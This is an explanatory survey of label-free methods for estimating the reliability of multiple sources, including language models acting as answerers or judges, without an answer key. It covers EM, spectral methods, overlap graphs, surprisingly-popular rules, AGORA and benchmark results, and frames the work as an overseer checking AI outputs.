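
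Philosophers still dispute how far this reasoning goes. Olsson criticised the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen for holding that less probable information deserves more confidence when two witnesses agree on it. Bovens, Fitelson and colleagues (2002), in *Too odd (not) to be true?*, replied that there was a good deal of truth in Cohen's claim and that the witnesses in Olsson's model were not independent in the standard sense. Olsson accepted some of their improvements to the model but not their defence of Cohen.

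### Removing the mirror

More than two options can also rule out the mirror solution. With K options, the mirror image of an accuracy p is 2/K − p. If there are ten options and one source is right 30% of the time, its mirror accuracy would be −10%, which is impossible. All the accuracies flip together, so a single source with accuracy above 2/K rules out the mirror solution.

When every source's accuracy is below 2/K, two solutions fit the pairwise agreement rates, but the rate at which three sources agree can distinguish them. For example, with four options, three sources that are each right 40% of the time agree in pairs on 28% of items, and so do three sources that are each right 10% of the time. But all three give the same answer on 8.8% of items in the first case and 8.2% in the second. An overseer would need thousands of items to detect this difference.

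Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, turn this into a general result. They prove that the reliabilities are *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data would determine them uniquely, under these assumptions:

- The task itself fixes the possible answers, and there are K of them, with K at least 3.
- A source reports the true answer with probability π, its reliability, and otherwise picks one of the other K − 1 answers at random, each with equal probability.
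- A source's reliability is the same on every question.
- Given the question and its true answer, the sources' reports are independent.
- At least three sources have a reliability different from 1/K.

Nothing on the list requires any source to be better than chance. The result holds even if all of them are worse.

For the proof, they rescale each reliability to s = (Kπ − 1)/(K − 1), which is the edge a when K = 2. They also give every source a number for every option: 1 − 1/K if the source chose that option and −1/K if it did not. Multiplying the numbers of two sources, adding up over the options and averaging over the items gives a measure of agreement between the two, and the same steps work for three sources:

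M₂ = ((K − 1)/K) × s₁s₂

M₃ = ((K − 1)(K − 2)/K²) × s₁s₂s₃

Dividing the second by the first cancels s₁ and s₂:

s₃ = (K/(K − 2)) × M₃/M₂

This formula has no square root, so it determines the sign. With two options, the factor K − 2 makes M₃ zero for any sources, so the mirror solution is possible again.

The result does not guarantee that EM will find the right reliabilities, and it depends on assumptions that do not hold for real language models. When Rozza and colleagues fitted their model to single answers from nine language models, the best-fitting solution they found got about 9% of the answers right, while one with a worse fit got about 72%.

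### Many sources at once

With ten sources, there are 36 ways to choose two others to pair with A, and each choice gives a slightly different estimate of A's edge. Spectral methods use all the pairs together.

Parisi and colleagues start with the covariance of each pair of sources, coding yes as 1 and no as −1. Covariance is the average product of two sources' answers minus the product of their averages. It equals m when answers are balanced and errors are symmetric, but it is still useful when they are not. For example, two systems that answer yes to everything agree on every item, but their covariance is zero.

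For conditionally independent sources, the covariance of sources i and j is

(1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)

Here π is the *balanced accuracy*, the average of a source's accuracy on true-yes items and on true-no items, and b is the share of true-yes items minus the share of true-no items. Apart from its diagonal, the covariance matrix therefore matches a rank-one matrix, in which each source has one number and each entry is the product of two sources' numbers. The leading eigenvector of the rank-one matrix gives those numbers, up to a common factor and sign. The diagonal has to be filled in separately, because a source's covariance with itself doesn't follow this pattern. One way is to take logarithms, which turns the products into sums and gives a set of linear equations.

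The factor 1 − b² is the same for every pair, so the overseer can rank the sources without knowing what fraction of the functions are open, but she needs that fraction to estimate their accuracies. If only 10% of the functions were open and she assumed half were, she would estimate a balanced accuracy of 74% for a source whose actual balanced accuracy was 90%.

Parisi and colleagues also use the eigenvector to combine the answers. Their Spectral Meta-Learner (SML) weights each source in proportion to 2π − 1, which approximates the log-odds weight for sources close to chance. The approximation underweights a source that is much better than the rest, a weakness they acknowledge. If a 90% source disagrees with five 60% sources, the log-odds weights favour the strong source by 2.20 to 2.03, but the SML weights favour the other five by 1.0 to 0.8.

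In a simulation with 100 sources and 600 items, the source with the largest eigenvector entry was the most accurate at least 80% of the time. The sources' balanced accuracies ranged from 30% to 80%, so many were worse than chance. The team also applied the method to 33 machine-learning programs on 17 real datasets. Where the programs were close to conditionally independent, the leading eigenvector accounted for more than 80% of the total in the covariance table. Where many programs barely beat chance, its share averaged about 51%. An overseer can compute this share without an answer key, and a low share suggests that the model doesn't fit.

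### A good start for EM

A majority vote is sometimes a poor starting point for EM. On each of the 17 datasets, Parisi and colleagues found that starting EM from SML gave a median accuracy at least as high as starting it from the majority vote. The difference was greatest on datasets with many weak programs, where starting from the majority vote sometimes gave poor results.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with good starting estimates and enough sources and items, a single round of EM gets every answer right with high probability. For the one-coin model, they calculate each source's starting accuracy with the three-source formula, adapted to K options, and switch to the mirror solution if the average is below 1/K. For full confusion matrices, they divide the sources into three groups and treat each group's average answer as a single source. This requires each group, but not each member,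 to favour the correct answer on average.

The proof for full confusion matrices requires many items. The number grows with the fifth power of the number of options, and with the inverse thirteenth power of a measure of how well the groups distinguish the answers. The condition for the one-coin model is much milder.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the careful start made little difference to EM's final answers. On artificial data with 100 sources, each of which answered a fifth of 1,000 questions, EM was wrong on 7.6% from either start, compared with 18.9% for majority voting. On five real datasets, the results from the two starts were within about one percentage point of each other, and both beat voting every time. Two other methods with mathematical guarantees did much worse. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, they were wrong 40% and 49% of the time, compared with 10% for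 voting. The researchers suspect that those methods rely on idealised assumptions that the data did not meet.

### How many items it takes

All these estimates become more accurate as the number of items grows, but slowly. The typical error in an agreement rate shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving the error takes four times as many items. The three-source formula can magnify that error because it divides by m₂₃, which is close to zero when sources 2 and 3 are weak.

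The counts for the firm's program were exact averages, but counts from a real set of 200 functions would vary. B and C would agree on 104 functions, give or take about seven. If they agreed on 102 and the other two counts stayed the same, the formula would put A's accuracy at 107%. If they agreed on 100, the formula would divide by zero. With these accuracies, B and C would agree on 100 functions or fewer about 31% of the time.

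| Other two sources | Items | Answer key? | Standard error of A's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% accurate | 10,000 | no | 5 points |
| 90% accurate | 200 | no | 2.5 points |
| any | 200 | yes | 2 points |

If B and C are 60% accurate, the overseer would learn less about A's accuracy from even 10,000 unlabelled functions than from 200 with known answers. A cleverer algorithm would not help, because under these assumptions the three agreement rates already contain all the information about accuracy in the reports. If B and C were as accurate as A, 200 unlabelled functions would be nearly as useful as 200 with known answers.

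With more sources to choose from, the overseer can avoid dividing by a small number. Zhang and colleagues estimate each source's accuracy using the two others whose agreement is furthest from chance. Their guarantee therefore depends on the third-best source, where sources are ranked by how far they are from chance in either direction, so a reliably wrong source counts as good. If the third-best source's distance from chance halves, the proof requires at least 64 times as many items.

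More items improve the estimates of reliability but add no evidence about any particular answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the sources are too few or too weak, every method will get a fixed share of the answers wrong, however many items it has. Even an overseer who knew the exact accuracies of A, B and C would be right on only 90% of the functions.

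## Sources that cover partly overlapping domains

The three-source formula uses the agreement rate between every pair of sources, so each pair must have answered some of the same items. Often, some pairs have no items in common. For example, a firm may send its payment code to two AI systems and its login code to two others, and websites and volunteers mostly choose their own subjects. The overseer can then calculate agreement rates for only some of the pairs.

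### Which pairs have to overlap

We can draw the sources as a graph, with a node for each source and a link between any two that answered some of the same items. *Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers* (Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2017) works out which graphs let an overseer recover the sources' reliabilities. It uses the same yes-or-no model as the three-source formula, where a is a source's edge over a coin toss and each link gives one equation, such as m₁₂ = a₁a₂.

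If we knew a₁, the rest would be easy. The link between sources 1 and 2 gives a₂ = m₁₂/a₁, the next link gives a₃ = m₂₃/a₂, and so on through every source connected to the first. To find a₁ itself, we need a route that leaves source 1 and comes back. When the route has an odd number of links, all the other edges cancel. For five sources in a ring,

m₁₂ × m₃₄ × m₅₁ ÷ (m₂₃ × m₄₅) = a₁²

When the number of links is even, a₁ cancels as well. For four sources in a ring,

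m₁₂ × m₃₄ ÷ (m₂₃ × m₄₁) = 1

which is true whatever the accuracies are and so tells the overseer nothing.

Pairwise agreement therefore determines how far each source's accuracy is from chance only if every connected part of the graph contains an *odd cycle*, a ring with an odd number of sources. Ma and colleagues prove that this condition is also sufficient if every linked pair of sources has unlimited items in common and no source along the route guesses at random.

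Suppose that A shares items with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, and that each of these pairs agrees on 66% of its common items. At least two sets of accuracies fit:

| | A | B | C | D | Agreement on every link | Agreement of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 90% | 70% | 90% | 70% | 66% | 82% |
| Second solution | 82% | 75% | 82% | 75% | 66% | 70% |

A and C could have any accuracy from 66% to 100%, and the more accurate they are, the less accurate B and D must be. The same ambiguity arises in every connected graph without an odd cycle, because the sources split into two groups and each source shares items only with sources in the other group. If we multiply the edge of every source in one group by some number and divide the edge of every source in the other group by it, no agreement rate changes.

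The overseer can find out which row of the table is right by giving A and C some items in common. With 200 shared items, their agreement rate would identify the right row more than 95% of the time. Knowing the accuracy of one source would also be enough. If she knows that B is right 70% of the time, B's edge is 0.4, so A's edge is 0.32 ÷ 0.4 = 0.8. She can also send a batch of items to three sources, which creates a triangle.

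Each connected part of the graph has its own mirror solution, even if it contains an odd cycle. Two separate groups of sources therefore allow four solutions, and the overseer has to assume separately for each group that its sources do better than chance.

Even a connected graph can fail to identify the truthful sources if the connection runs through a source that answers at random. *Aggregating Crowdsourced Binary Ratings* (Dalvi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2013) describes an example in which one group of users answers half of the items and is always right, while another group answers the other half and is always wrong. A single user answers every item at random. Members of each group always agree with one another, and the random user agrees with everyone half the time. The graph is connected and has many triangles, but the agreement rates can't show which group is right.

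### How little overlap is enough

When the number of items is limited, the shape of the graph also affects how precise the estimates are. Estimates that rely on a long chain of links are less precise because each link adds the error of another measured rate. Ma and colleagues reduce this error by finding the edges that best fit all the rates at once, with more weight on pairs that share more items. They tested their method on 11 simulated workers, using one graph in which every pair overlapped and another in which a single worker overlapped with each of the others and there was only one triangle. The method worked on both graphs, while its closest competitor, the EM algorithm with a spectral start, did much worse on the sparse one.

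Dalvi and colleagues give error bounds for arbitrary patterns of overlap. The bounds are useful when the graph has good *expansion*, which roughly means that no large group of sources shares only a few items with the rest. In the simplest case, where each source answers D items and each item gets Δ answers, the bound on the mean squared error of the estimated edges shrinks roughly as 1/Δ + 1/√D, compared with 1/D for an overseer who has an answer key. More items per source reduce only the second term, so beyond some point lowering the bound much further requires more sources per item.

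Thin overlap is a bigger obstacle to estimating full confusion matrices. Several methods with guarantees rely on counts of how three sources answered the same item, and three sources share fewer items than two do. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) uses counts from pairs of sources instead.

An overseer who can assign the items herself must decide how many answers to collect. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) addresses this for random assignment. It measures the quality of a pool of workers by q, the average of their squared edges. If a tenth of the workers are always right and the rest guess, q is 0.1. To reduce the error rate to ε, the paper's method needs a number of answers per item proportional to (1/q) × log(1/ε). In the worst case, no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Majority voting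 needs a number proportional to (1/q²) × log(1/ε), which is ten times as many for this pool, ignoring constants.

The method resembles the circular calculations of truth discovery, but when it weighs a source's answer to an item, it estimates the source's reliability only from its answers to other items. This prevents the answer from counting as evidence for its own reliability.

The advantage over voting disappears when the sources overlap too little. With ℓ answers per item and r items per source, (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² must exceed 1. In the example pool, with five answers per item, each source would have to answer at least 27 items. Karger and colleagues found that below the threshold their method did no better than majority voting, and that EM behaved similarly. They also tested the method on 28 paid workers who compared colours in 50 tasks. The theoretical threshold was about five answers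 per task, but the method began to beat voting at about eight.

AI systems only partly fit this theory. A system can answer thousands of items, which makes r large. But the theory assumes a big pool of workers who each appear once, while the overseer has a few systems and can use them repeatedly. That could help her. Karger and colleagues found no significant worst-case gain from adapting assignments to earlier answers when workers never return, and they concluded that such designs help only when workers have lasting reputations.

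### Different accuracy in different domains

Language models are better at some tasks than others, but all these results assume that a source is equally good at everything. In the pool of nine small models Rozza and colleagues tested, for example, the best at school mathematics problems was among the weakest overall.

A single reliability per source can then mislead even when every source answers every item. Suppose half of a program is database code and half is network code:

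| | Database code | Network code | True overall accuracy | Three-source estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 75% | 79% |
| B | 90% | 60% | 75% | 79% |
| C | 60% | 90% | 75% | 64% |

A and B agree on 67% of all functions, and each agrees with C on 58%. All three are equally accurate overall, but the formula gives C a much lower accuracy estimate because A and B have the same strengths and C has different ones. With weights based on these estimates, A and B would outvote C on network code, even though C is right 80% of the time when they both disagree with it on that code.

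If the overseer analyses the two halves separately, the formula gives the right accuracies for both. But each domain then needs its own odd cycle and its own assumption about the mirror solution. Suppose that A and B share only database items, B and C only network items, and C and A only payment items. The overlap graph for the whole program is a triangle, but each domain has only one link, so the overseer has three equations for six unknown accuracies.

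Each domain also needs enough items. If the overseer divides 200 unlabelled items evenly among four domains, the standard error of A's estimated accuracy doubles in each domain. It rises from 2.5 to 5 percentage points when the other two sources are 90% accurate.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2015), in *FaitCrowd*, tested how splitting data by topic affects accuracy, using 2,103 quiz questions that people had answered through a phone app. They sorted the questions into 12 topics and ran eight existing truth discovery methods on each topic separately. Seven of the eight made more errors than they had on the undivided data, and the error rate of the Investment method rose from 11.5% to 24.8%. The average user had given fewer than six answers in all, or about one for every two topics. On a second dataset, where 18 information extraction systems had given an average of 141 answers each, splitting by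 topic helped four of seven methods, though only one by more than a percentage point.

### Sharing data between domains

FaitCrowd, the method in that paper, fits one model to all the data instead of splitting it. From the words of the questions and the answers, it jointly estimates the topics, the true answers and each source's skill on each topic. It assumes that each question has one topic and that all skills come from the same bell curve. A source with few answers on a topic therefore gets a skill estimate near the average, and a longer record can move that estimate further away.

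On the quiz questions, FaitCrowd was wrong 4.0% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the best existing method and 9.8% for majority voting. One question drew 25 votes for A, 12 for B, 4 for C and 7 for D. The correct answer was D, and FaitCrowd found it because the seven who chose it had strong records on the topic. The researchers used a search to choose the number of topics for each dataset, and an overseer would need a way to do this without an answer key.

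Other methods do without fixed topics and estimate reliability afresh for each question. Guha, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothie*, do this for language models that write free text. They turn each answer into a vector, so that similar texts lie close together, and measure the squared distances between the models' answers. If the models' errors are independent and centred on the true answer, the average squared distance d between two models is the sum of their own average squared errors. Three models then give

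error of model 1 = ½ × (d₁₂ + d₁₃ − d₂₃)

For example, distances of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 give errors of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. The global version of Smoothie averages the distances over all questions. The local version averages only over the questions most similar to the current one, on the assumption that a model is about equally good at similar questions. On mixtures of different tasks, the local version was up to 7 points more accurate. Using fewer similar questions makes the estimate more specific but leaves less data to average.

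If some pairs of sources have no common items, the formula for distances also needs an odd cycle among the pairs that do. If those pairs form a square with corners A, B, C and D in order, we could add a small amount to the errors of A and C and subtract it from those of B and D without changing any of the four distances.

*SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2024) trains a small language model to read each question and predict the verdicts of several larger models acting as judges. The predictions are based on estimates of the true answer and of each judge's skill. In one version, the skills vary with the text of the question. The method assumes that most judges do better than chance and that their errors are independent given the question and its true answer.

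Letting skills vary changed accuracy by only −0.1 to +0.2 points compared with one set of skills per judge, across three datasets and two sizes of judge. Each dataset contained one kind of task, so there may have been little variation to find. With only 1,000 items, the results were noisy and did not always beat majority voting. Sun and colleagues also used 250 labelled items per task to choose settings, which an overseer without an answer key could not do.

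Sometimes the text of a question does not indicate its domain. *Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types* (2023) extends the one-coin model to items of two hidden types, easy and hard, and gives each worker a separate reliability on each type. It assumes the workers as a group are further from chance on the easy items.

### Separate trust records for AI agents

AI agents that share a memory sometimes write contradictory things to it. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) presents software that resolves these conflicts and keeps a separate trust score for each agent in each domain. The score is the share of the agent's past claims in that domain that proved correct. Every agent starts at 0.5 in a new domain, however good its record elsewhere, so an agent can't use its reputation in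 coding to overrule a medical specialist. Scores drift back towards 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days, so a score of 0.9 falls to 0.7 after a month without new results.

For high-stakes decisions, the software uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval instead. An agent that was right 9 times out of 10 gets 0.60, and one that was right 90 times out of 100 gets 0.83.

The scores change only when someone outside the system rules on a claim, so this is not truth discovery. The software therefore avoids the circular reasoning but needs known answers in every domain. Keeping the domains strictly separate also discards information, since skill at one programming task is usually some evidence of skill at a similar one.

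In a test on synthetic data, the software combined trust with evidence and recency and left close cases undecided. It decided 58% of the cases and was right in 69% of those. With every trust score fixed at 0.5, it decided 33% and was right in 63% of those. The trust records helped, but Jlassi and colleagues did not compare them with a single overall score per agent, so we can't tell how much the separation by domain contributed. Keeping the latest claim gave the correct result more often (in 57% of all cases, against 40%), but it also replaced a correct claim with a wrong one in three times as many cases.

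### Sources that choose what to answer

Many sources choose which items to answer. Dalvi and colleagues note that users tend to rate what they know about. Similarly, a language model may decline questions that are hard for it. This selection can bias the estimates even if every answer is sincere.

Suppose A, B and C are each right on about 95% of easy items and 55% of hard ones, and half the items are easy. A and C answer everything, but B answers only the easy items. B's agreement rates with A and with C are therefore measured only on easy items, while the agreement rate between A and C is measured on all items. If the overseer puts these three rates into the formula, she gets an accuracy of 82% for A, whose true accuracy is 75%, and an impossible 113% for B.

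Comparing the systems only on items that all three answered gives the correct accuracy for each on easy items, 95%, but doesn't measure how B would do on hard ones. The estimate is still sound for weighting B's answers as long as B keeps choosing items the same way. It would be far too high if the overseer began requiring an answer to every item.

Most methods don't account for whether a source chooses to answer a question. Rozza and colleagues, for instance, average each model's reliability over only the questions it answered. *A Effective Truth Discovery Algorithm with Multi-Source Sparse* (2018) is an exception, because it gives each source a "silent rate" and uses it in the calculation along with the source's rates of true and false claims.

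An overseer of AI systems can assign items to them at random and ask for an answer to each one, with a separate mark for low confidence, which is seldom possible with websites. Differences in difficulty then even out across pairs of systems. Random assignment also makes it harder for a system to predict which of its answers the overseer won't compare with another system's.

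## Results when the sources are language models

Researchers have tested label-free methods on panels of language models that all answer the same questions, which avoids the problem of sources having too few questions in common. The models in these tests make mistakes but have no incentive to deceive.

### Nine small models

In October 2026, Rozza and colleagues tested nine models with at most 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The 1,560 questions were 120 school mathematics problems and 1,440 multiple-choice questions about science, academic subjects and how short texts were likely to continue. EM estimated one reliability per model from the unlabelled answers to half of the questions. The team then used these fixed estimates to weight the models' answers to the other half, scored the results, and averaged the scores over ten random splits.

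Each model gave a main answer and eight further answers generated with some randomness. The method can count each of those eight as one-eighth of a vote. Suppose one model answers A five times and B three times, and another answers C five times and B three times. If the models have equal weight, B wins with 6/8 of a vote against 5/8 each for A and C, even though neither model chose B most often.

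The method multiplies each fraction by the model's weight, log(πm/(1 − π)), where π is the model's estimated reliability and m is the number of rival answers. A model that does worse than chance gets a negative weight, as the weakest of the nine models did.

| Evidence from each model | Equal weights | Weights from an answer key | Label-free weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main answer only | 63.0% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
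| Most common of the eight answers | 63.1% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| All eight, as fractions of a vote | 71.4% | 76.2% | 76.9% |

The label-free method reached 76.9%, about 2.0 points above the best single model (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.6). Part of that lead came from extra sampling on the mathematics problems. When the best model also used the most common of its eight answers on those problems, the lead shrank to 1.6 points, with a confidence interval whose lower end was zero.

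Keeping the fractions added 8.4 points to a plain majority vote, and weighting the models added another 5.5. Extra sampling alone doesn't explain the first gain, because a vote on each model's most common answer scored only 63.1%. The size of each gain depends on the order, however. If we add the weights first, they account for 9.3 points and the fractions for 4.6.

With only one answer per model, an overseer using the label-free weights would have scored 72.3%. The best single model scored 75.0%, but the overseer would have needed an answer key to identify it.

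Weighting each model by its accuracy against an answer key did no better than weighting models without labels. The label-free weights were 0.6 points ahead, but the interval ran from −0.6 to 2.0 after Rozza and colleagues accounted for random variation from refitting both methods. This doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good, and it tests only one way of using labels. The team also trained a scoring program on labelled answers, which matched the label-free method at 76.7%.

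### What the weights achieved

About four-fifths of the label-free method's lead over the best model came from the 120 mathematics problems. The method got 79.8% of them right, while the best model overall, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, got only 59.8%. But weighting all the models equally already gave 78.3%, so the estimated reliabilities contributed little to the lead on these problems.

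The weights contributed far more on the text-continuation questions, raising accuracy from 67.1% to 73.9%. The best model scored 73.7% on the same questions. So on most of the benchmark, the weights brought a mixed panel up to the level of its best member, but not much beyond it. That is still useful to an overseer who can't tell which member is best.

Rozza and colleagues also ran the method on every possible panel of three, five or seven of the nine models. It did at least as well as the panel's best member on 82% of the three-model panels, 96% of the five-model panels and 100% of the seven-model panels. On three-model panels it was still 0.7 points worse than the best member on average, because it lost by a wide margin on some weak panels.

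The method's probabilities were much too high. On average, it gave its chosen answer a 99.1% chance of being right, but its actual accuracy was 76.9%. One reason is that it counts eight answers from the same model as eight separate pieces of evidence. When they were counted as one, average confidence was still 91.7%. The models also shared wrong answers more often than they would if their errors were independent, which makes their agreement look like stronger evidence than it is.

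### When the best fit is the wrong one

With one answer per model, the best-fitting solution was right only about 9% of the time. It gave the strongest models very low reliabilities, so it treated their answers as evidence that those answers were wrong. An overseer could easily end up with this solution. EM avoided it when every reliability started at 0.6, but reached it on all ten splits when they started at 0.3, and in 56 of 200 runs from random starting points.

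The usual precaution of running EM from many starting points and keeping the best fit would have selected the bad solution here. It does work with all eight answers, where 247 of 250 runs reached the same good solution and the other three fitted much worse.

The method can fail on small panels even with eight answers per model. When Rozza and colleagues counted the eight answers as a single piece of evidence, the method collapsed on 58 of the 84 three-model panels, with an average accuracy of 15.8%. It attributed nearly every disagreement to all three models being wrong. Counting the answers as eight pieces of evidence prevented the collapse on every panel but made the probabilities less realistic.

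An overseer can detect this failure without an answer key by checking how often the method agrees with the most popular answer. On one split, the collapsed method agreed on 17% of questions, compared with 67% for the panels that worked. A warning triggered by agreement below 40% would have caught 54 of the 58 failures and raised two false alarms.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Another family of methods compares the votes for an answer with the votes expected for it. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) introduced the idea for human crowds. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

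Suppose 65% of a group answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but they predict on average that 75% will. "No" gets 35% of the votes when people expected 25%, so the rule picks "no", which is right because the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this can often foresee the common mistake, while those who make the mistake expect most others to agree with them.

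MIT reported that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. The rule also needs no track record, and *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* contrasts it with statistical methods that require data from many questions.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the rule to language models. It calculated the predictions from the table of answers instead of asking the models for them. If model 2 answers "yes", for example, the prediction for model 1 is the share of questions with a "yes" from model 2 on which model 1 also answered "yes".

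For yes-or-no questions with symmetric errors, we can rewrite this version as a weighted vote. Let m again be twice the rate at which two sources agree, minus 1, and let M be a source's average m with all the others. The surprisingly popular rule then gives the source a weight of 1 − M, so a source counts for less the more it agrees with the rest. This is a poor way to weight sources when they agree because they are correct.

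Ai and colleagues therefore reversed the rule. Their Inverse Surprising Popularity (ISP) is based on what the predictions would have been if the other models had given different answers, which changes the weight to 1 + M. They prove that if errors are conditionally independent and no model is worse than chance, the right answer's average lead is at least as large under ISP as under majority voting, and at least as large under majority voting as under the original rule.

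In the paper's example, two models are always right and two guess between two options. If both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied. The reliable models have an M of 1/3 and the guessers have an M of 0, so ISP scores the right answer higher, by 2.67 to 2. The original rule scores the wrong answer higher, by 2 to 1.33.

Ai and colleagues suggest that the original rule works for people because human crowds have stronger systematic biases than language models do. The source of the predictions may also matter, since a person can know that a mistake is common, while a prediction calculated from the table reflects only the pattern of agreement.

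### From agreement to weights

ISP would not help with the firm's program. It would assign weights of 1.16 to A and 1.10 each to B and C, so B and C would still outvote A whenever they agreed. With three sources and yes-or-no questions, every weight lies between 1 and 2 if no source is worse than chance, so ISP can never overrule two sources that agree.

Ai and colleagues also propose a rule called Optimal Weight, which extends the log-odds weights to K options. A source with accuracy x gets the weight log((K − 1)x/(1 − x)). The accuracies are unknown, so they offer two label-free ways to estimate them:

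- OW-L looks for the accuracies that best reproduce the table of agreement. For the firm's program it would match the three-source formula and follow A.
- OW-I treats ISP's answers as the answer key. For the firm's program those are the majority's answers, so B and C would go on outvoting A, as they did under the hard version of EM.

These methods were tested on three tasks: picking the better of two chatbot responses (56,380 pairs), answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test of academic knowledge (109,820 questions), and predicting whether women enrolled in an Indian health programme would listen to their next call (11,785 cases). The panel consisted of GPT-4o and three smaller open models.

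| Method | Better response | MMLU | Health calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| ISP | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| Dawid–Skene | 73.1% | 90.1% | 85.5% |
| OW-L and OW-I | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |

The gains over voting were small, at no more than 1.5 points, and none of the methods matched the best model on MMLU. The older Dawid–Skene model came within about half a point of the new methods on every task.

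OW-L and OW-I were equally accurate on this panel but could differ widely on weaker ones. On the health calls, a panel of three weak models and one strong one scored 70.1% with majority voting, 68.5% with OW-I and 84.3% with OW-L. OW-L probably just followed the strong model, since it scored exactly the same on three other panels that included that model. OW-I learned from answers that the weak majority had already made unreliable, as it would in the firm's program.

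Rozza and colleagues ran both methods on their own multiple-choice questions, where OW-L scored 71.3% and OW-I 71.6%. Their EM method scored 72.4% on the same single answers, which was not significantly better. Both methods' accuracy estimates ranked the nine models almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.97) but were too high for every model, by an average of 14 points for OW-L and 10 for OW-I. An overseer could have used these estimates to decide which model to trust more, but not whether any model was accurate enough.

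### Models as judges

Sun and colleagues tested SkillAggregation, which uses a small reading model to help combine the verdicts of other models acting as judges, on panels of up to ten small judges and panels of five larger ones:

| Task | Judges | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | SkillAggregation-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting made-up statements in dialogue | small | 76.2% | 76.8% | 81.1% |
| | large | 80.8% | 80.9% | 84.8% |
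| Telling true answers from false ones | small | 67.5% | 67.8% | 68.8% |
| | large | 83.6% | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| Predicting which response people prefer | small | 63.9% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| | large | 70.6% | 70.6% | 70.7% |

SkillAggregation-X is the version that lets a judge's skill vary with the question. Its only large gains were on the dialogue task, and better estimates of the judges' skill explain only part of them. When Sun and colleagues trained the small reading model to imitate the majority vote, it scored 78.8% with the small judges, 2.6 points higher than the majority vote itself. The reading model seems to have had some ability of its own at this task, which in effect made it an extra judge.

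On the preference task, some small judges tended to prefer whichever response came first. Asking every judge twice, with the responses in both orders, raised majority voting's score from 63.9% to 66.3%, a larger gain than any method of combining the answers produced.

SkillAggregation was also sensitive to its settings. In tests by Rozza and colleagues, SkillAggregation-X got 49.6% of the multiple-choice questions right with its published setting. It got 73.2% right after they used 250 labelled questions to choose a better setting, still below the 76.6% of their own method. Sun and colleagues had also used some labelled examples to remove judges that did no better than chance.

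### Quality as a matter of degree

A summary is rarely just right or wrong, so judges often rate it from 1 to 5. The Dawid–Skene model treats the five ratings as unrelated categories and estimates 20 free parameters per judge. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, uses the order of the ratings and needs only five parameters per judge.

AGORA assumes that each item has a hidden quality θ, which can take any value. A judge gives it a rating of k or higher with probability

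1/(1 + e^−(αθ − β(k)))

The thresholds β(k) describe how strict the judge is. The judge's *discrimination*, α, describes how strongly its ratings respond to quality. With a threshold of 0 and an α of 2, a good item (θ = 1) reaches the rating 88% of the time and a poor one (θ = −1) 12% of the time. With an α of 0.2, the figures are 55% and 45%, so the rating barely distinguishes good items from poor ones. An EM procedure estimates the items' hidden qualities together with each judge's thresholds and discrimination, and a judge's influence on the result grows roughly with α².

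Ahn drew 100 random panels of five from ten judges, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared the combined scores with human ratings. The table shows rank correlations when each panel had rated only 50 items:

| Method | News summaries | Dialogue | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 | 0.715 | 0.441 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.702 | 0.420 |
| Average without the least-agreeing judge | 0.538 | 0.719 | 0.452 |
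| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.728 | 0.450 |

With so few items, Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain average. In one simulation with five quality levels, where both models' assumptions held, Ahn calculated that Dawid–Skene would eventually need about twelve times as many items as a version of AGORA to reach the same accuracy. But AGORA did only slightly better than simply dropping the judge that agreed least with the others, and on translations it did slightly worse.

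AGORA's advantage was much larger when some judges were useless. Ahn took panels of five or seven judges and added eight more that rated news summaries at random. The correlation fell from 0.523 to 0.410 for the plain average, but only from 0.550 to 0.548 for AGORA. Random judges are easy to detect because they don't agree with any of the others. Comparing judges with each other doesn't reveal a bias they all share, and Ahn warns that the combined scores inherit it.

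### Questions that someone can mark

All these experiments used questions with answer keys or human ratings. They can show that a method recovers known answers without seeing them, and that its weights do about as well as weights computed from the answer key. An overseer who expects the same on questions that nobody can grade has to assume that the models' errors there follow a similar pattern.

In Rozza and colleagues' results, the method's accuracy depended heavily on whether the correct answer was also the most popular one. It was, on 61% of the benchmark questions, and the method got 95.7% of those right. On another 33%, at least one model gave the correct answer but it did not win the most votes. The method got 55.5% of those right, compared with 6.2% for majority voting. If harder questions swapped those two shares and accuracy within each group stayed the same, overall accuracy would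 fall from about 77% to about 66%. It would probably fall further, because EM would also be learning the models' reliabilities from worse answers.

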